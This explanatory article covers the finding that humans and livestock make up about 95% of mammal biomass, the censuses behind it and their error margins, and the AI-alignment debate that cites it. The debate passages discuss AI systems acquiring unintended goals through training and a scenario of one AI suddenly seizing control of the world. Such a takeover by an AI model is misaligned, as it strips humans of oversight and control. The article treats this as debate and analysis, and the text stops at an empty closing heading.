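# Human and livestock dominance of mammal biomass as a measure of human evolutionary success

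## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Humans and their domesticated animals make up about 95% of the world's mammals by weight. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) puts humans at 36% of the total, livestock and pets at 59%, and wild mammals, on land and at sea, at 5%. Conservationists use these figures to show how little wildlife remains. Some people who argue about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use this kind of dominance as evidence about human motives.

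Some researchers expect AI training to produce powerful systems with goals that nobody intended, and their favourite precedent is human evolution. Natural selection shaped human brains by favouring whatever spread genes, yet people generally pursue other goals, such as food, company and career success, and many use contraception. These researchers argue that AI training might go wrong in the same way. Optimists disagree that selection failed in the human case. Humans number about eight billion, live on every continent and, together with their livestock, outweigh all wild mammals by nineteen to one. The optimists think the motives that led to this success must still work roughly as selection shaped them to.

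Whether that answer works depends on what counts as evolutionary success, and on whether a species' success is evidence of what its members want. Both sides use a few technical terms that are easy to confuse.

### Measures of a whole species

The *biomass* of a group is the total mass of its living individuals, or their number multiplied by their average weight. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023), the study behind the 95% figure, estimates that Africa's half a million savanna elephants have a biomass of about 1.3 million tonnes. That figure is live (or wet) weight. Some researchers instead report only the mass of carbon, which is roughly 15% of an animal's live weight. Greenspoon and colleagues convert live weight to carbon by dividing by six, because they take two thirds of a mammal's body to be water and about half of the rest to be carbon. Two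 figures for the same animals can therefore differ more than sixfold because of the unit alone.

*Abundance* is the number of living individuals. There are 20 million European roe deer and only 1.5 million moose in the world, yet the moose weigh slightly more in total. About two thirds of all wild land mammals are bats, but bats make up less than a tenth of their total weight.

*Geographic range* is the area, or the spread of habitats, in which a species lives. The wild boar's native range runs from western Europe to eastern Asia. The red kangaroo numbers about 10 million but lives only in Australia.

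These quantities can rank the same species differently, and the choice between them depends on what one wants to know. Ecologists like biomass because it lets them compare animals of very different sizes. Mice and bats would dominate a plain count, and, as Our World in Data points out, such a count would be a poor guide to how much of the world's food and land each kind of animal uses. Greenspoon and colleagues present their totals as a benchmark for trends in wildlife and for human impact. Using such a total to measure evolutionary success requires a separate argument. A *yardstick* is any quantity proposed as the measure of a species' evolutionary success, and biomass is only one candidate.

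### Measures of competition within a species

Biologists who study natural selection mostly use a different kind of measure, which compares individuals or gene variants with their rivals in the same population.

*Fitness* is the expected contribution of an individual or a gene variant to later generations, relative to its rivals. If brown rabbits raise six young to breeding age on average, and otherwise identical white rabbits raise four, the brown rabbits have one and a half times the fitness of the white ones. If the white rabbits raised eight, the brown rabbits would be less fit, even though they still raised six. Because fitness is an expectation, a brown rabbit killed by lightning was no less fit than its littermates.

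*Inclusive genetic fitness* counts an individual's own reproduction plus their effects on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by relatedness. Relatives matter because they carry copies of the same genes. A parent shares half of their genes with a child, and an aunt shares about a quarter with a niece. If a woman helps her sister raise two children who would otherwise have died, she has done as much for her own genes as if she had borne one more child. Writers on AI often shorten the phrase to IGF and use it more loosely to mean "spreading one's genes".

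*Relative frequency* is the share of a gene's copies in a population that are of a given variant. Each person carries two copies of most genes, so 1,000 people carry 2,000 copies, and if 500 of those are of one variant, its relative frequency is 25%. If the population then doubles to 2,000 people and the copies of that variant rise from 500 to 800, its relative frequency falls to 20%, because there are now 4,000 copies in total. The variant has done well if success is measured by the number of copies, but not if it is measured by relative frequency.

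The relative frequencies of all the variants of a gene always add up to 100%, so growth in the species cannot raise them all. A population can double in number and weight while every frequency stays the same, in which case natural selection has changed nothing. Biomass, abundance and range can therefore measure growth that does not show up in relative frequencies.

### The evolution analogy

The comparison between human evolution and AI training is older than today's language models. *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), an essay by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, observes that no human had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century. Sex feels pleasant whether or not it could lead to a child. People feel no instinctive revulsion at condoms, though a creature built to care about its genes presumably would.

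Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the version of the argument to which the optimists later replied. He wrote in 2022 that optimizing apes for inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) "doesn't make the resulting humans optimize ...". Apes eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good, and they can't do otherwise because they can't reason about genes. Humans could now choose their meals and partners by working out the consequences for their IGF, but they predictably don't. "Instead, they invent condoms", Soares wrote. He expects something similar when an AI system's abilities suddenly grow. The system's alignment, meaning the fit between its goals and the goals its makers had in mind, may have looked good while the system was weak, but he expects it to prove "shallow" and fail to carry over once the system can do much more.

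Evolution has no intentions, so talk of what it "tries" or "wants" is shorthand. The blogger dynomight describes the underlying process in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*. People either leave copies of their genes in the next generation or they do not, and the genes that get through can be copied again. Over many generations, this works much like an optimization algorithm. It gave humans a set of simpler goals, which dynomight lists from a 2010 psychology paper: immediate bodily needs such as food and warmth, safety, friends and family, status, getting a mate, keeping a mate, and looking after children. Spreading genes is not on the list, and a friend who starts a weekly board game night will say she did it because it is fun.

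In the distant past, people who pursued the goals on that list would usually have left descendants as well. Under modern conditions, pursuing those goals no longer leads to descendants as reliably. A person who cared only about spreading their genes would now give up on romance and career and donate sperm or eggs to as many strangers as possible, but few people feel any desire to do this. One Dutch man may have about 1,000 biological children from donating sperm, and dynomight can think of no other reproductive strategy that comes close.

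MIRI's *The Problem*, published on the institute's website in February 2025, draws the parallel with AI explicitly. Developers choose a loss function, a formula that scores the system's behaviour, rather than writing goals into a modern AI system by hand. An automatic procedure then repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers to improve the score. The procedure keeps whatever scores well, regardless of the system's goals, just as natural selection operated regardless of what apes wanted. Any inner goal that produces the right behaviour during training will pass, including one that produces different behaviour under new conditions.

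MIRI says this happened to people. Natural selection's target was simple and exact, but the goals that ended up in human brains were complicated and only "fragile correlates" of it. A liking for sweet and fatty food was a reliable guide to nutrition until technology made junk food possible. MIRI grants that the training of neural networks is much less random than natural selection, but holds that the two are still alike in the way that matters, because both find simple solutions that are just good enough and then build on those.

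Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the theme in their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Judging by the book's online *Resources for Chapter 4*, the fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", covers what AIs will want and how gradient descent, the usual training procedure, differs from natural selection. On the day the book came out, the economist Robin Hanson paraphrased its core in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) as the claim that knowing a mind was produced by selection or training tells you little about what it will want elsewhere. Someone watching early humans evolve could not easily have predicted ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception. Peacocks' taste for giant colourful tails would have been just as hard to predict.

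Hanson's paraphrase of the book differs slightly in emphasis from the 2022 version. Soares stressed then that human motives do not aim at fitness, while the book, as Hanson reads it, stresses that an observer could not have predicted those motives. An argument from the success of the human species bears more directly on the 2022 version, because motives can be unpredictable and still serve fitness.

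The analogy usually combines two claims. The first is that humans do not treat spreading their genes as their overriding aim and constantly trade it off against other things. The second is that an AI whose goals were tied to human wishes as loosely as human goals are tied to genetic fitness would produce a terrible future. A person can accept the first claim without accepting the second, and the optimists' reply counts mainly against the second.

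### The dominance argument

The reply has four steps:

1. Humans dominate other mammals by some yardstick, such as numbers, weight or range.
2. That yardstick reflects what evolution favours.
3. So human motives still serve fitness, even though people rarely aim at it.
4. So the human case gives less reason to fear misaligned AI than the evolution analogy suggests.

Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) makes the case for human evolutionary success at length, using the number of gene copies as an example of a measure. A commenter on the essay proposed a population's total body mass as a good approximation to evolutionary success, and added that only cattle do better than humans by this measure, because humans breed them for food. The 95% figure applies the same idea more broadly, and it depends on counting cattle together with humans.

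Step 1 causes little trouble, because humans are plainly numerous, heavy in total and widespread, and the remaining questions are mostly about measurement. The dispute is over steps 2 and 3. Step 2 is a claim about natural selection, so the difference between the two groups of measures above matters. A census describes a whole species, whereas fitness compares rivals within it. Step 3 uses the condition of the species to draw a conclusion about the minds of its members. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a follow-up to Cannell's essay, attributes much of the disagreement to the word "humans", which can mean individual people or humanity as a whole. Soares's complaint was about what individual people want, while Cannell's evidence is about humanity. Someone could accept that humanity has done very well by evolution's standards and still doubt that this says much about people's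 motives.

Cannell and other optimists hold that human dominance is real evolutionary success and shows that evolved motives still work. Katja Grace makes a similar argument in *Have we really forsaken natural selection* (2023), but measures success by prolonged existence instead of numbers or weight. Their main opponents agree with Yudkowsky's *Evolving to Extinction* (2007) that selection changes the relative frequencies of gene variants within a population and does not favour the dominance of species. Others, including one person who replied to Grace, think that evolutionary success has no single correct measure and that the history of life therefore cannot settle whether humans have achieved it.

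## How the world's mammals were weighed

The 95% figure is the latest in a line of estimates that goes back to Vaclav Smil, an environmental scientist at the University of Manitoba. In his 2003 book *The Earth's Biosphere*, Smil estimated the mass of life on Earth, including people and their animals. BioNumbers' *Estimates of the biosphere's human biomass*, an entry in a Harvard database of biological quantities, lists his figure for humans as 40 million tonnes of carbon. A companion entry, *Estimates of the biosphere's domesticated vertebrates biomass*, lists 100 to 120 million tonnes of carbon for domesticated animals. Multiplying by six to get live weight gives about 240 million tonnes of people and 600 to 720 million tonnes of domesticated animals. Later researchers raised the human figure by more than half, only partly because the population had grown. Their livestock figure is still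 within Smil's range.

In March 2014 Randall Munroe, who draws the webcomic xkcd, turned Smil's data into a chart called "Land Mammals". The Rewilding Institute's *Earth's Land Mammals by Weight* (2014) noted that Munroe credited Smil's book "plus a few other sources". Each square in the chart stands for a million tons of mammals. Gizmodo's *All the World's Land Mammals Compared By Weight* explained that dark grey squares represent people, pale grey squares livestock and pets, and green squares wild animals. Elephants are barely visible. Business Insider's *This Chart Shows How Utterly Humans Dominate Earth's Land Mammals* (2014) ran the chart with a line from a more recent paper in which Smil put humanity's mass at roughly ten times that of all wild land mammals. Munroe left out whales and seals, which noticeably changes the percentages.

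The first of the modern censuses, *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018), estimated the carbon in every major group of organisms, from plants to viruses. Bar-On and colleagues knew of only two similar earlier attempts, one from the early 1970s and Smil's. Mammals were a small part of the total, as humans hold only about 0.01% of the carbon in living things. The estimates were 0.06 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of carbon for humans, 0.1 for livestock and 0.007 for wild mammals. Mongabay's *Biomass study finds people are wiping out wild mammals* (2018) put wild mammals at just over 4% of total mammal biomass.

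Ron Milo's laboratory at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel produced both the 2018 estimate and the 2023 census by Greenspoon and colleagues. The census replaced the single 2018 number for wild mammals with estimates for thousands of species. Our World in Data used the 2018 figures in an earlier version of its article, then switched to the 2023 ones.

### Headcount times body weight

Nobody weighs the world's mammals directly, so both the headcounts and the average weights behind a biomass figure are estimates.

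The sum for people is short. United Nations data put the 2021 population at about 7.95 billion, and the researchers assume an average weight of 50 kg, which would be low for adults alone but is reasonable for a population that includes children:

7.95 billion × 50 kg = 397.5 billion kg, or about 398 million tonnes.

Greenspoon and colleagues report a human biomass of about 390 million tonnes, which corresponds to 7.8 billion people at an assumed average of 50 kg each. A 2% difference in the population count hardly matters here, but the assumed weight matters a little more. If the true average were 55 kg, humanity would weigh another 40 million tonnes, about as much as all the world's marine mammals.

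For livestock, the researchers used 2018 headcounts by country from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Because farm animals differ in size by region, the researchers multiplied each count by a typical regional weight from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's guidelines for national greenhouse gas inventories. The total is about 630 million tonnes, including about 420 million tonnes of cattle and about 40 million tonnes of pigs.

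Dogs are harder to estimate because no agency counts them. Our World in Data's appendix gives the global dog population as 987 billion, a misprint for 987 million. At the assumed 22 kg per dog, 987 million dogs weigh about 22 million tonnes, whereas 987 billion would weigh some twenty times as much as all the world's mammals. Even 987 million is on the high side. Our World in Data found that commonly cited estimates run from 700 to 900 million, which would lower the weight to between 15 and 20 million tonnes. Around a quarter of the 987 million live in rural China, where the underlying source assumes one dog for every 2.9 people. Cats add only about 2.3 million tonnes, based on 600 million cats at 3.75 kg each.

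Wild land mammals required most of the work. Greenspoon and colleagues found global population estimates for 392 species. They took 382 of these from the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's register of how close each species is to extinction. The Red List had no totals for the other ten, such as the white-tailed deer of the Americas, but the researchers looked for estimates elsewhere because these species were large and widespread enough to weigh a lot together.

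The average weight per animal is based on an assumed mix of 60% adults and 40% young animals weighing half as much in each population, which makes it 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8 times the adult weight. The census has 45 million white-tailed deer with a total mass of 2.7 million tonnes, or 60 kg per deer, which fits an adult weight of 75 kg. Together the 392 species weigh about 12 million tonnes.

Another 4,413 species had no global count, so the researchers estimated their numbers with a statistical model. They first divided the population of each counted species by the size of its range to get a density in animals per square kilometre. Then they trained the model, using a machine-learning method called support vector regression, to predict that density from body mass, range size, extinction-risk category, taxonomic order (such as rodents or bats) and trophic level, which is an animal's position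 in the food chain. Finally, they ran it on the uncounted species. If the model predicts two animals per square kilometre for a species with a range of 100,000 square kilometres and an average weight of 5 kg, the estimate is 200,000 animals with a biomass of 1,000 tonnes.

A species' range map includes many places where the species does not live, so Greenspoon and colleagues counted only the habitats within each range that suit the animal. They left out about 1,500 species that had no range data, reasoning that such poorly known animals are usually rare and would add almost nothing to the total. The modelled species weighed about 10 million tonnes, which brought the total for wild land mammals to 22 million tonnes.

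The researchers estimated the biomass of marine mammals without a model, by multiplying population counts by average body weights. Global counts exist for 72 of the 121 species and partial counts for another 23. The total came to about 39 million tonnes. Large whales make up most of this, even though there are few of them. Some 100,000 fin whales account for 8 million tonnes.

Greenspoon and colleagues also had to decide which animals to count as wild. They excluded black rats, brown rats and house mice, which thrive in cities. They counted feral pigs in North America and Australia as wild boar, but grouped feral dogs with pets. Most of these choices make little difference next to a billion tonnes of people and livestock. Dogs are a partial exception, because they weigh about as much as all wild land mammals combined. Counting every dog as wild would roughly double the wild total on land,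 to about 4% of land mammal biomass.

### Why 94%, 95%, 96% and 98% all circulate

The 2018 census gives carbon and the 2023 one gives live weight, so the table below multiplies the older figures by six.

| | 2018 census, carbon (million tonnes) | 2018 census, live weight (million tonnes) | 2023 census, live weight (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60 | 360 | 390 |
| Livestock | 100 | 600 | 630 |
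| Wild mammals | 7 | 42 | 60 |
| Wild share of total | 4.2% | 4.2% | 5.6% |

The two censuses' figures for people and livestock agree to within 10%. This is reassuring about the arithmetic but only weak confirmation of the figures, because the same laboratory produced both censuses and assumed 50 kg per person in each. The estimate for wild mammals rose by over 40%, mostly because the figure for marine mammals rose from about 24 million tonnes of live weight in Bar-On and colleagues' census to 39 million in the later one. The figure for land mammals rose only from about 18 to 22 million.

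The estimate that humans and livestock make up 96% of mammal biomass comes from the 2018 census, which put wild mammals at 7 parts in 167, and the 95% figure comes from the 2023 census. The share changed because the estimate was revised, not because wildlife recovered.

Wild mammals make up about 5.5% of mammal biomass in the 2023 census. This share varies slightly depending on whether pets are counted, so it can round to 5% or 6%. Our World in Data shows 5%. Scientific American's *All of humanity weighs six times as much as all wild mammals* gives 6%, which would make the human and livestock share 94%.

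The 98% figure for people and livestock covers only land mammals. They weigh 1,020 million tonnes, against 20 million tonnes of wild land mammals, which leaves a wild share of 1.9%. The 2018 census also gives 98% on land. Our World in Data's *Just ten species make up almost half the weight* (2025) uses the land-only figure and explains in a note that the wild share rises to about 5% with marine mammals included. Both percentages are correct for what they cover, but 98% is wrong for "the world's mammals" because it excludes whales, which make up more than half of the wild total.

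Rounding distorts ratios more than it does shares. Our World in Data writes that humans weigh more than seven times as much as all wild mammals, which is the ratio of 36% to 5%. Dividing the tonnages (390 ÷ 61) gives about 6.4. Similarly, humans and their animals outweigh wild mammals by nineteen to one when the ratio is calculated from the rounded shares of 95% and 5%, but by closer to seventeen to one when it is calculated from the tonnages.

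### How wrong the wild figures could be

Greenspoon and colleagues had population counts for only 6% of wild land mammal species, but those species make up about 55% of the estimated weight. This is because biologists tend to count large animals, which make up most of the mass. Ten species account for around 40% of the total.

The other 45% is much less certain. To test the model, the researchers repeatedly hid a random tenth of the counted species, trained the model on the rest and compared its predictions with the real densities. The predictions were typically off by a factor of about five and a half (an error of 1.7 on a natural logarithmic scale). For animals under a kilogram, they used a simpler version without range size, because the small mammals with known populations tend to be unusual ones with small ranges. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of ten (an error of 2.3).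 These are poor predictions for any single species. For example, the 2023 population estimate for the wild boar, second on the list by total weight, came from the model, and two years later the same group cut it from 30 million to 20 million.

The errors in individual species' estimates only partly cancel when thousands of species are added up. If a species' true population is as likely to be five times the model's prediction as one-fifth of it, the populations above their predictions add far more animals than those below remove, so the true average is higher than the typical prediction. Greenspoon and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each prediction by the standard factor e^(σ²/2), where σ is the model's typical error on the logarithmic scale. The factor is about 4 for σ = 1.7 and about 14 for σ = 2.3. Most of the 10 million tonnes in uncounted species therefore comes from the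 correction, which assumes that the errors follow a bell-shaped distribution on that scale. Leaving out the 10 million tonnes altogether would lower the wild share of all mammals from about 5.6% to 4.8%.

The totals have wide margins of error. Few of the population reports gave a margin, so the researchers assumed that the estimate for each counted species could be off by a factor of two in either direction. The published margins for the heaviest species were all narrower than that. The researchers then added up all the low ends and all the high ends, as if every estimate might be wrong in the same direction at once. This gave 13 to 38 million tonnes for wild land mammals and 20 to 80 million for marine mammals.

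Those limits can be put through the same division as before:

| | Wild land mammals (million tonnes) | Wild marine mammals (million tonnes) | Wild share of all mammals | Wild share on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ends | 13 | 20 | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| Central estimates | 22 | 39 | 5.6% | 2.1% |
| High ends | 38 | 80 | 10.4% | 3.6% |

Wild mammals' share of mammal biomass reaches 10% if every wild estimate is too low by as much as the researchers allow. Even then, people alone would outweigh all wild mammals by more than three to one. Our World in Data slightly overstates the case when it writes that the share is "far less than 10%" whatever the assumptions.

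Luca Santini and two other ecologists argued in a published comment that Red List population reports are a poor basis for estimating global biomass. They proposed multiplying population densities measured in local field studies by the size of each species' range. For just 158 species this gave 55 million tonnes, two and a half times the 2023 estimate for all wild land mammals. They also reported that they could not reproduce the figures for seven of the ten heaviest marine species.

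In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) repeated the calculation and found that about 85% of the 55 million tonnes came from ten large species that experts already survey closely. Extrapolating from local densities would give ten times as many blue wildebeest as those experts find. It would also give twenty eastern grey kangaroos for every person in Australia, whereas the 2023 census put their number at about 20 million. These figures are probably too high because researchers study animals where they are plentiful, so the densities they measure overstate the average across a species' range. Many of the local measurements are also decades old and predate steep declines. Greenspoon and colleagues admitted a few small mistakes in the marine figures and said correcting them changed the total by less than 1%.

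The reply is convincing for large, well-monitored animals. It is less convincing for small, widespread ones such as bats, for which Greenspoon and colleagues had few global counts. Expert counts can also be too low. For example, the kangaroo figures date from 2011 and cover only areas with commercial hunting, according to Our World in Data. But the undercount would have to be very large to change the main result. If wild land mammals weighed 100 million tonnes, nearly double what Santini and colleagues found for their 158 species, people and livestock would still make up 91% of land mammal biomass and 88% of all mammal biomass.

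### The change since 1850

In October 2025 Greenspoon and another group of colleagues from Milo's laboratory published a reconstruction of mammal biomass since 1850. According to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), the biomass of wild mammals fell from about 200 million tonnes to 60 million, while that of humans and domesticated mammals together rose from about 200 million to 1,100 million.

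| | 1850 (million tonnes) | Today (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and domesticated mammals | 200 | 1,100 |
| Wild marine mammals | 130 | 40 |
| Wild land mammals | 50–70 | 20 |

The range of 50 to 70 million tonnes for wild land mammals in 1850 reflects rounding in the published summaries. Subtracting 130 million tonnes of marine mammals from the 200 million tonnes of all wild mammals leaves 70 million, but Our World in Data reports 50 million from the same study.

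On these numbers, humans and their animals made up about half of all mammals by weight in 1850, and between 74% and 80% of those on land. People dominated the land by this measure well before most industrial growth, when the human population was far smaller than it is today.

Humans and livestock now make up 95% of mammal biomass, more because their own biomass grew than because wild mammals declined. If wild mammals had stayed at 200 million tonnes while humans and livestock grew as they did, humans and livestock would now make up 85% of the total. If humans and livestock had stayed at 200 million tonnes while wild mammals declined, their share would be 77%. Fossil fuels and modern farming supplied much of the extra energy needed for the growth.

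Industrial whaling caused the decline at sea, killing most of the large whales, mainly in the mid-twentieth century. Restrictions began in the 1960s, and a full ban on commercial hunting of great whales followed in 1986, but the populations have only partly recovered. Greenspoon and colleagues noted in 2023 that there were once more than ten times as many blue whales as there are now.

The numbers for 1850 are less certain than those for today, and least certain for wild land mammals. The researchers drew on past population estimates from the UN and from HYDE, a database that reconstructs the history of human population and land use. These work reasonably well for people and livestock, but no one took a census of wild mammals in 1850. An error in the 1850 elephant population alone would noticeably change the estimated decline in wild land mammals. According to the Weizmann Institute, African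 elephants in 1850 weighed roughly as much as all wild land mammals do today, about 20 million tonnes. All the world's elephants now weigh less than 2 million tonnes. Elephants would therefore account for at least a third of the weight that wild land mammals have lost.

The journal's publisher is more cautious than the institute. Nature Asia's *Human movement surpasses that of all land animals* (2025) reports that wild mammal biomass has "more than halved", whereas the institute puts the fall at about 70%, and it advises caution with nineteenth-century data. It also describes the growth in the biomass of humans and domesticated mammals as nearly fivefold, although a rise from 200 to 1,100 million tonnes would be a factor of five and a half. A starting figure of 230 million, which rounds to 200 million, would explain the difference. A large fall in wild mammals and a several-fold rise in humans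 and livestock both seem well supported, but the exact factors are uncertain.

### The dispute over what came before

Estimates for the time before people spread across the world are less certain still, and experts' figures differ several-fold. The usual source is a 2008 paper by the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky. Bar-On and colleagues took from it a figure of 0.02 gigatonnes of carbon (about 120 million tonnes live weight) for wild land mammals before the extinctions of large animals that began around 50,000 years ago. They put today's wild land mammals at a seventh of that. Including marine mammals, they estimated that the total mass of mammals has grown about fourfold, because people and livestock more than made up for the loss. They warned that values from before humans "are very difficult to estimate accurately".

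Manzano, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, think the starting figure is far too low. They read Barnosky's estimate as about 200 million tonnes, well above the 120 million that Bar-On and colleagues took from the same paper. They contrast this with a 2016 study by Felisa Smith and colleagues, who compared the mass of large plant-eaters at various dates with the methane in air bubbles trapped in old ice. Grazing animals give off methane, so the gas is a rough check on how many there were. The study's data add up to about 800 million tonnes for the late Pleistocene, the period just before the last ice age ended.

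Manzano and colleagues also made their own estimate. They worked out that about 62 million square kilometres of land could have been open, heavily grazed country, including the cold northern grassland where mammoths lived. They assumed 10 tonnes of plant-eaters per square kilometre, which is typical of the grazed places they reviewed, from the Serengeti to the North American prairie when it still had its bison. That gives about 620 million tonnes. Another 71 million square kilometres of drier land and rainforest, at one tonne per square kilometre, brings the total to about 700 million tonnes.

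This calculation has the same weakness as the one Santini and colleagues proposed for living animals, because it also applies densities from well-stocked places to an enormous area. Many of the sites that Manzano and colleagues list are East African parks famous for their herds. They cite averages of 6.8 and 7.8 tonnes per square kilometre for Africa's more productive protected areas, though they argue that farms and blocked migration routes hold these down. Using 7 tonnes instead of 10 would give a total of about 500 million tonnes, still more than double Barnosky's figure on either reading. Manzano and colleagues were also interested in livestock policy. If wild herds were once nearly as heavy as today's livestock, then methane from grazing is partly natural and the case for cutting livestock numbers is weaker. That interest doesn't make them wrong, and the methane evidence comes from a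 separate method.

Genetic evidence suggests an intermediate figure. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* uses DNA to reconstruct the past population sizes of 139 large living species. It reports declines in 91% of them and estimates that the total biomass of large animals fell by 92% to 95% over the past 50,000 years. It suggests that the spread of humans fits the timing better than climate does. If all land mammals had declined in the same proportion, today's 22 million tonnes would imply an original 275 to 440 million. This comparison is rough because small mammals probably fared better than large ones.

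The present 95% does not depend on any of these baselines, because it compares only animals alive today. Wild land mammals have also declined severely on every estimate, by about 82% if they started at 120 million tonnes and 97% if they started at 700 million. How much people have added to the total is still uncertain, because it depends on the baseline. On the lowest baseline, land mammals now weigh nearly nine times what they did before the extinctions, and almost all of today's mass is new. On a baseline of 700 million tonnes, they weigh about one and a half times as much, and about two thirds of the weight of people and livestock replaces lost wild mammals.

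## The view that human dominance shows evolved motives still work

The fullest statement of the optimists' case, Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, compares humans with apes alive today, so the case does not depend on how many mammoths there once were. Cannell posted the essay on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of this debate. The forum's *Evolution* index dates it to 12 October 2023. A week later Cannell defended it in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a written dialogue with a critic who uses the pseudonym TekhneMakre.

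Cannell grants that many people do not put their genetic fitness first, but he thinks Soares commits the "naive engineer fallacy" of criticizing one detail of a design without checking how well the whole performs. In the AI scenario that Soares fears, people build systems to serve human goals and the systems wipe people out. The equivalent in evolution would be a species that became intelligent, lost interest in breeding and died out, but humans multiplied after becoming intelligent.

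### The score against other apes

Cannell sets the expected success of a typical great ape species at 1 and puts humans more than 10,000 times higher. Humans and chimpanzees have similar bodies, so a headcount is a fair substitute for a count of gene copies. In discussion, Cannell compared about 8 billion people with 100,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees and said the numbers for gorillas and orangutans were similar.

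| | Humans | Chimpanzees | Humans ÷ chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 8 billion | 100,000–300,000 | 27,000–80,000 |
| Biomass (tonnes) | 390 million | 4,000–12,000 | 33,000–98,000 |

The human biomass comes from the 2023 census, and the chimpanzee biomass assumes an average of 40 kg per animal, including the young. Humans exceed chimpanzees by a factor in the tens of thousands in both headcount and biomass. The biomass row mostly repeats the headcount, because the average person weighs only about a quarter more than the average chimpanzee.

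The ratio of people to chimpanzees would fall below 10,000 only if there were more than 800,000 chimpanzees. A more serious difficulty is that part of the gap exists because people have hunted apes and cleared their forests. But even if there were two million chimpanzees, people would outnumber them 4,000 to one.

### Why the yardstick is supposed not to matter

In a footnote, Cannell dismisses arguments over the exact definition of success as "irrelevant and uninteresting". His argument needs only a measure by which humans have not failed so far, and he defines failure as extinction or something close to it. He would count even a future with a few million people as a partial success. One critic objected that humans might end up with only 1% of the best possible score. Cannell replied that nobody calls a person with $100 billion a failure at being rich, even though the most anyone could own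 might be $100 trillion.

This makes the claim easier to defend, but it also makes the enormous score irrelevant, because chimpanzees are not extinct either and so pass the same test with a score of 1. Cannell in effect makes a modest claim, that intelligence did not destroy the human species, and a much bolder one, that humans are probably the most successful mammal species ever. The evidence for the modest claim is overwhelming, and one commenter who expected AI alignment to go badly readily accepted it. Whether survival is a demanding enough test is a separate dispute.

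The bolder claim depends more on how evolutionary success is measured. TekhneMakre objects that natural selection favours relative frequency, not the size of a species. Another commenter pointed out that measures can agree about the past and still disagree about the future. The history of life so far fits equally well with the idea that evolution favours copies of DNA molecules and the idea that it favours copies of the same information in any medium, including a computer. If people one day moved their minds into computers and abandoned their bodies, the result could be a total failure by the first measure and a great success by the second.

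Cannell answers that no such future has happened, so it cannot count as evidence. He is right that nobody can argue for AI doom by assuming that AI will wipe humans out. But some evidence about where humans are heading already exists. TekhneMakre, who reports actively hoping to end the era of DNA copying, counts people's stated intentions as part of the historical record.

### From a large population to working motives

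A large population does not by itself say anything about what people want. Cannell makes the connection by comparing two scores for the state of the world. One, E, is how well the world does by evolution's standard, which he takes to be human genetic fitness. The other, B, is how well it does by the standard of what human brains want. For about 10,000 years people have been changing the world to suit themselves, so they have been pushing up B. In Cannell's notation:

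W[T] = opt(W[0], B(W))

E(W[T]) = large

Here W[0] is the world at the start and W[T] is the world now, after people have optimized it for B. Although nobody was optimizing for E, the world now scores very highly on it. If B and E had conflicted badly, thousands of years of optimizing for B should have lowered E. Cannell concludes that any mismatch between them did little harm.

The timing of human population growth is the strongest part of the case for this view. Before farming there were perhaps five million people, only 17 to 50 times the number of chimpanzees today. Nearly all the growth came after people left the conditions in which their motives evolved. According to the evolution analogy, that is when those motives should have stopped serving fitness.

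The argument shows that pursuing B has been compatible with a high E, but not that B resembles E, because food, medicine and safety help people achieve almost any goal and also keep more of them alive. TekhneMakre similarly objects that people create technology for their own reasons, that technology gives them power, and that the extra copies of DNA are a temporary side effect.

Cannell also expects human motives to be indirect, because the brain runs on about 20 watts, which is too little to work out how each meal or friendship will affect the number of one's descendants. Hunger and affection guide behavior using much less energy. He thinks a creature that tried to calculate its fitness directly would do worse than one with good rough guides, so the lack of an explicit wish to spread genes is not evidence of a faulty design.

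He adds that evolution did not rely on a single drive, and that some people deliberately pursue descendants. His examples are aristocrats preoccupied with their bloodlines and men who go to great lengths, and even commit crimes, to father children through sperm donation. If the other drives failed too often, the genes of such people would become more common.

Cannell notes that people have used condom-like devices for at least 5,000 years and that many premodern peoples knew of contraceptive herbs. Contraception therefore did not prevent the population boom. But the old methods were much less reliable than modern ones, so their long history is weak evidence of what happens when nearly everyone can avoid having children.

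### Why individual failures do not count

Cannell insists that success be judged at the level of the species. In many species only a small fraction of individuals ever reproduce. For humans he puts the share at over half of women and perhaps under half of men. Natural selection acts on many variants, most of which fail, so he considers it normal for many people to be childless. He also thinks it makes no difference whether someone died young or chose not to have children, since the effect on the next generation is the same.

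TekhneMakre thinks the reason someone has no children is crucial. A girl who dies at twelve may have had ordinary motives, but a woman who could easily raise children and chooses not to has shown that she wants something else more.

Population growth depends mostly on averages rather than on individuals. If half of all couples have no children and the other half have five who all survive, the population grows by a quarter each generation. Cannell even says that a population can be "perfectly aligned" when nearly every individual in it is almost completely misaligned, because individual deviations cancel out.

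This limits Cannell's optimism about AI. He expects a similar result for AI if many systems exist side by side and none can take over. If the first system to cross some threshold suddenly seized control of the world, he says, the comparison with a species would no longer hold. It would be like one medieval person conquering the world by magic. He puts the chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness at 50% to 90%, and he accepts that this leaves a high risk of disaster. He considers a sudden AI takeover unlikely, but for reasons that have little to do with how many humans there are.

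### Other versions of the argument

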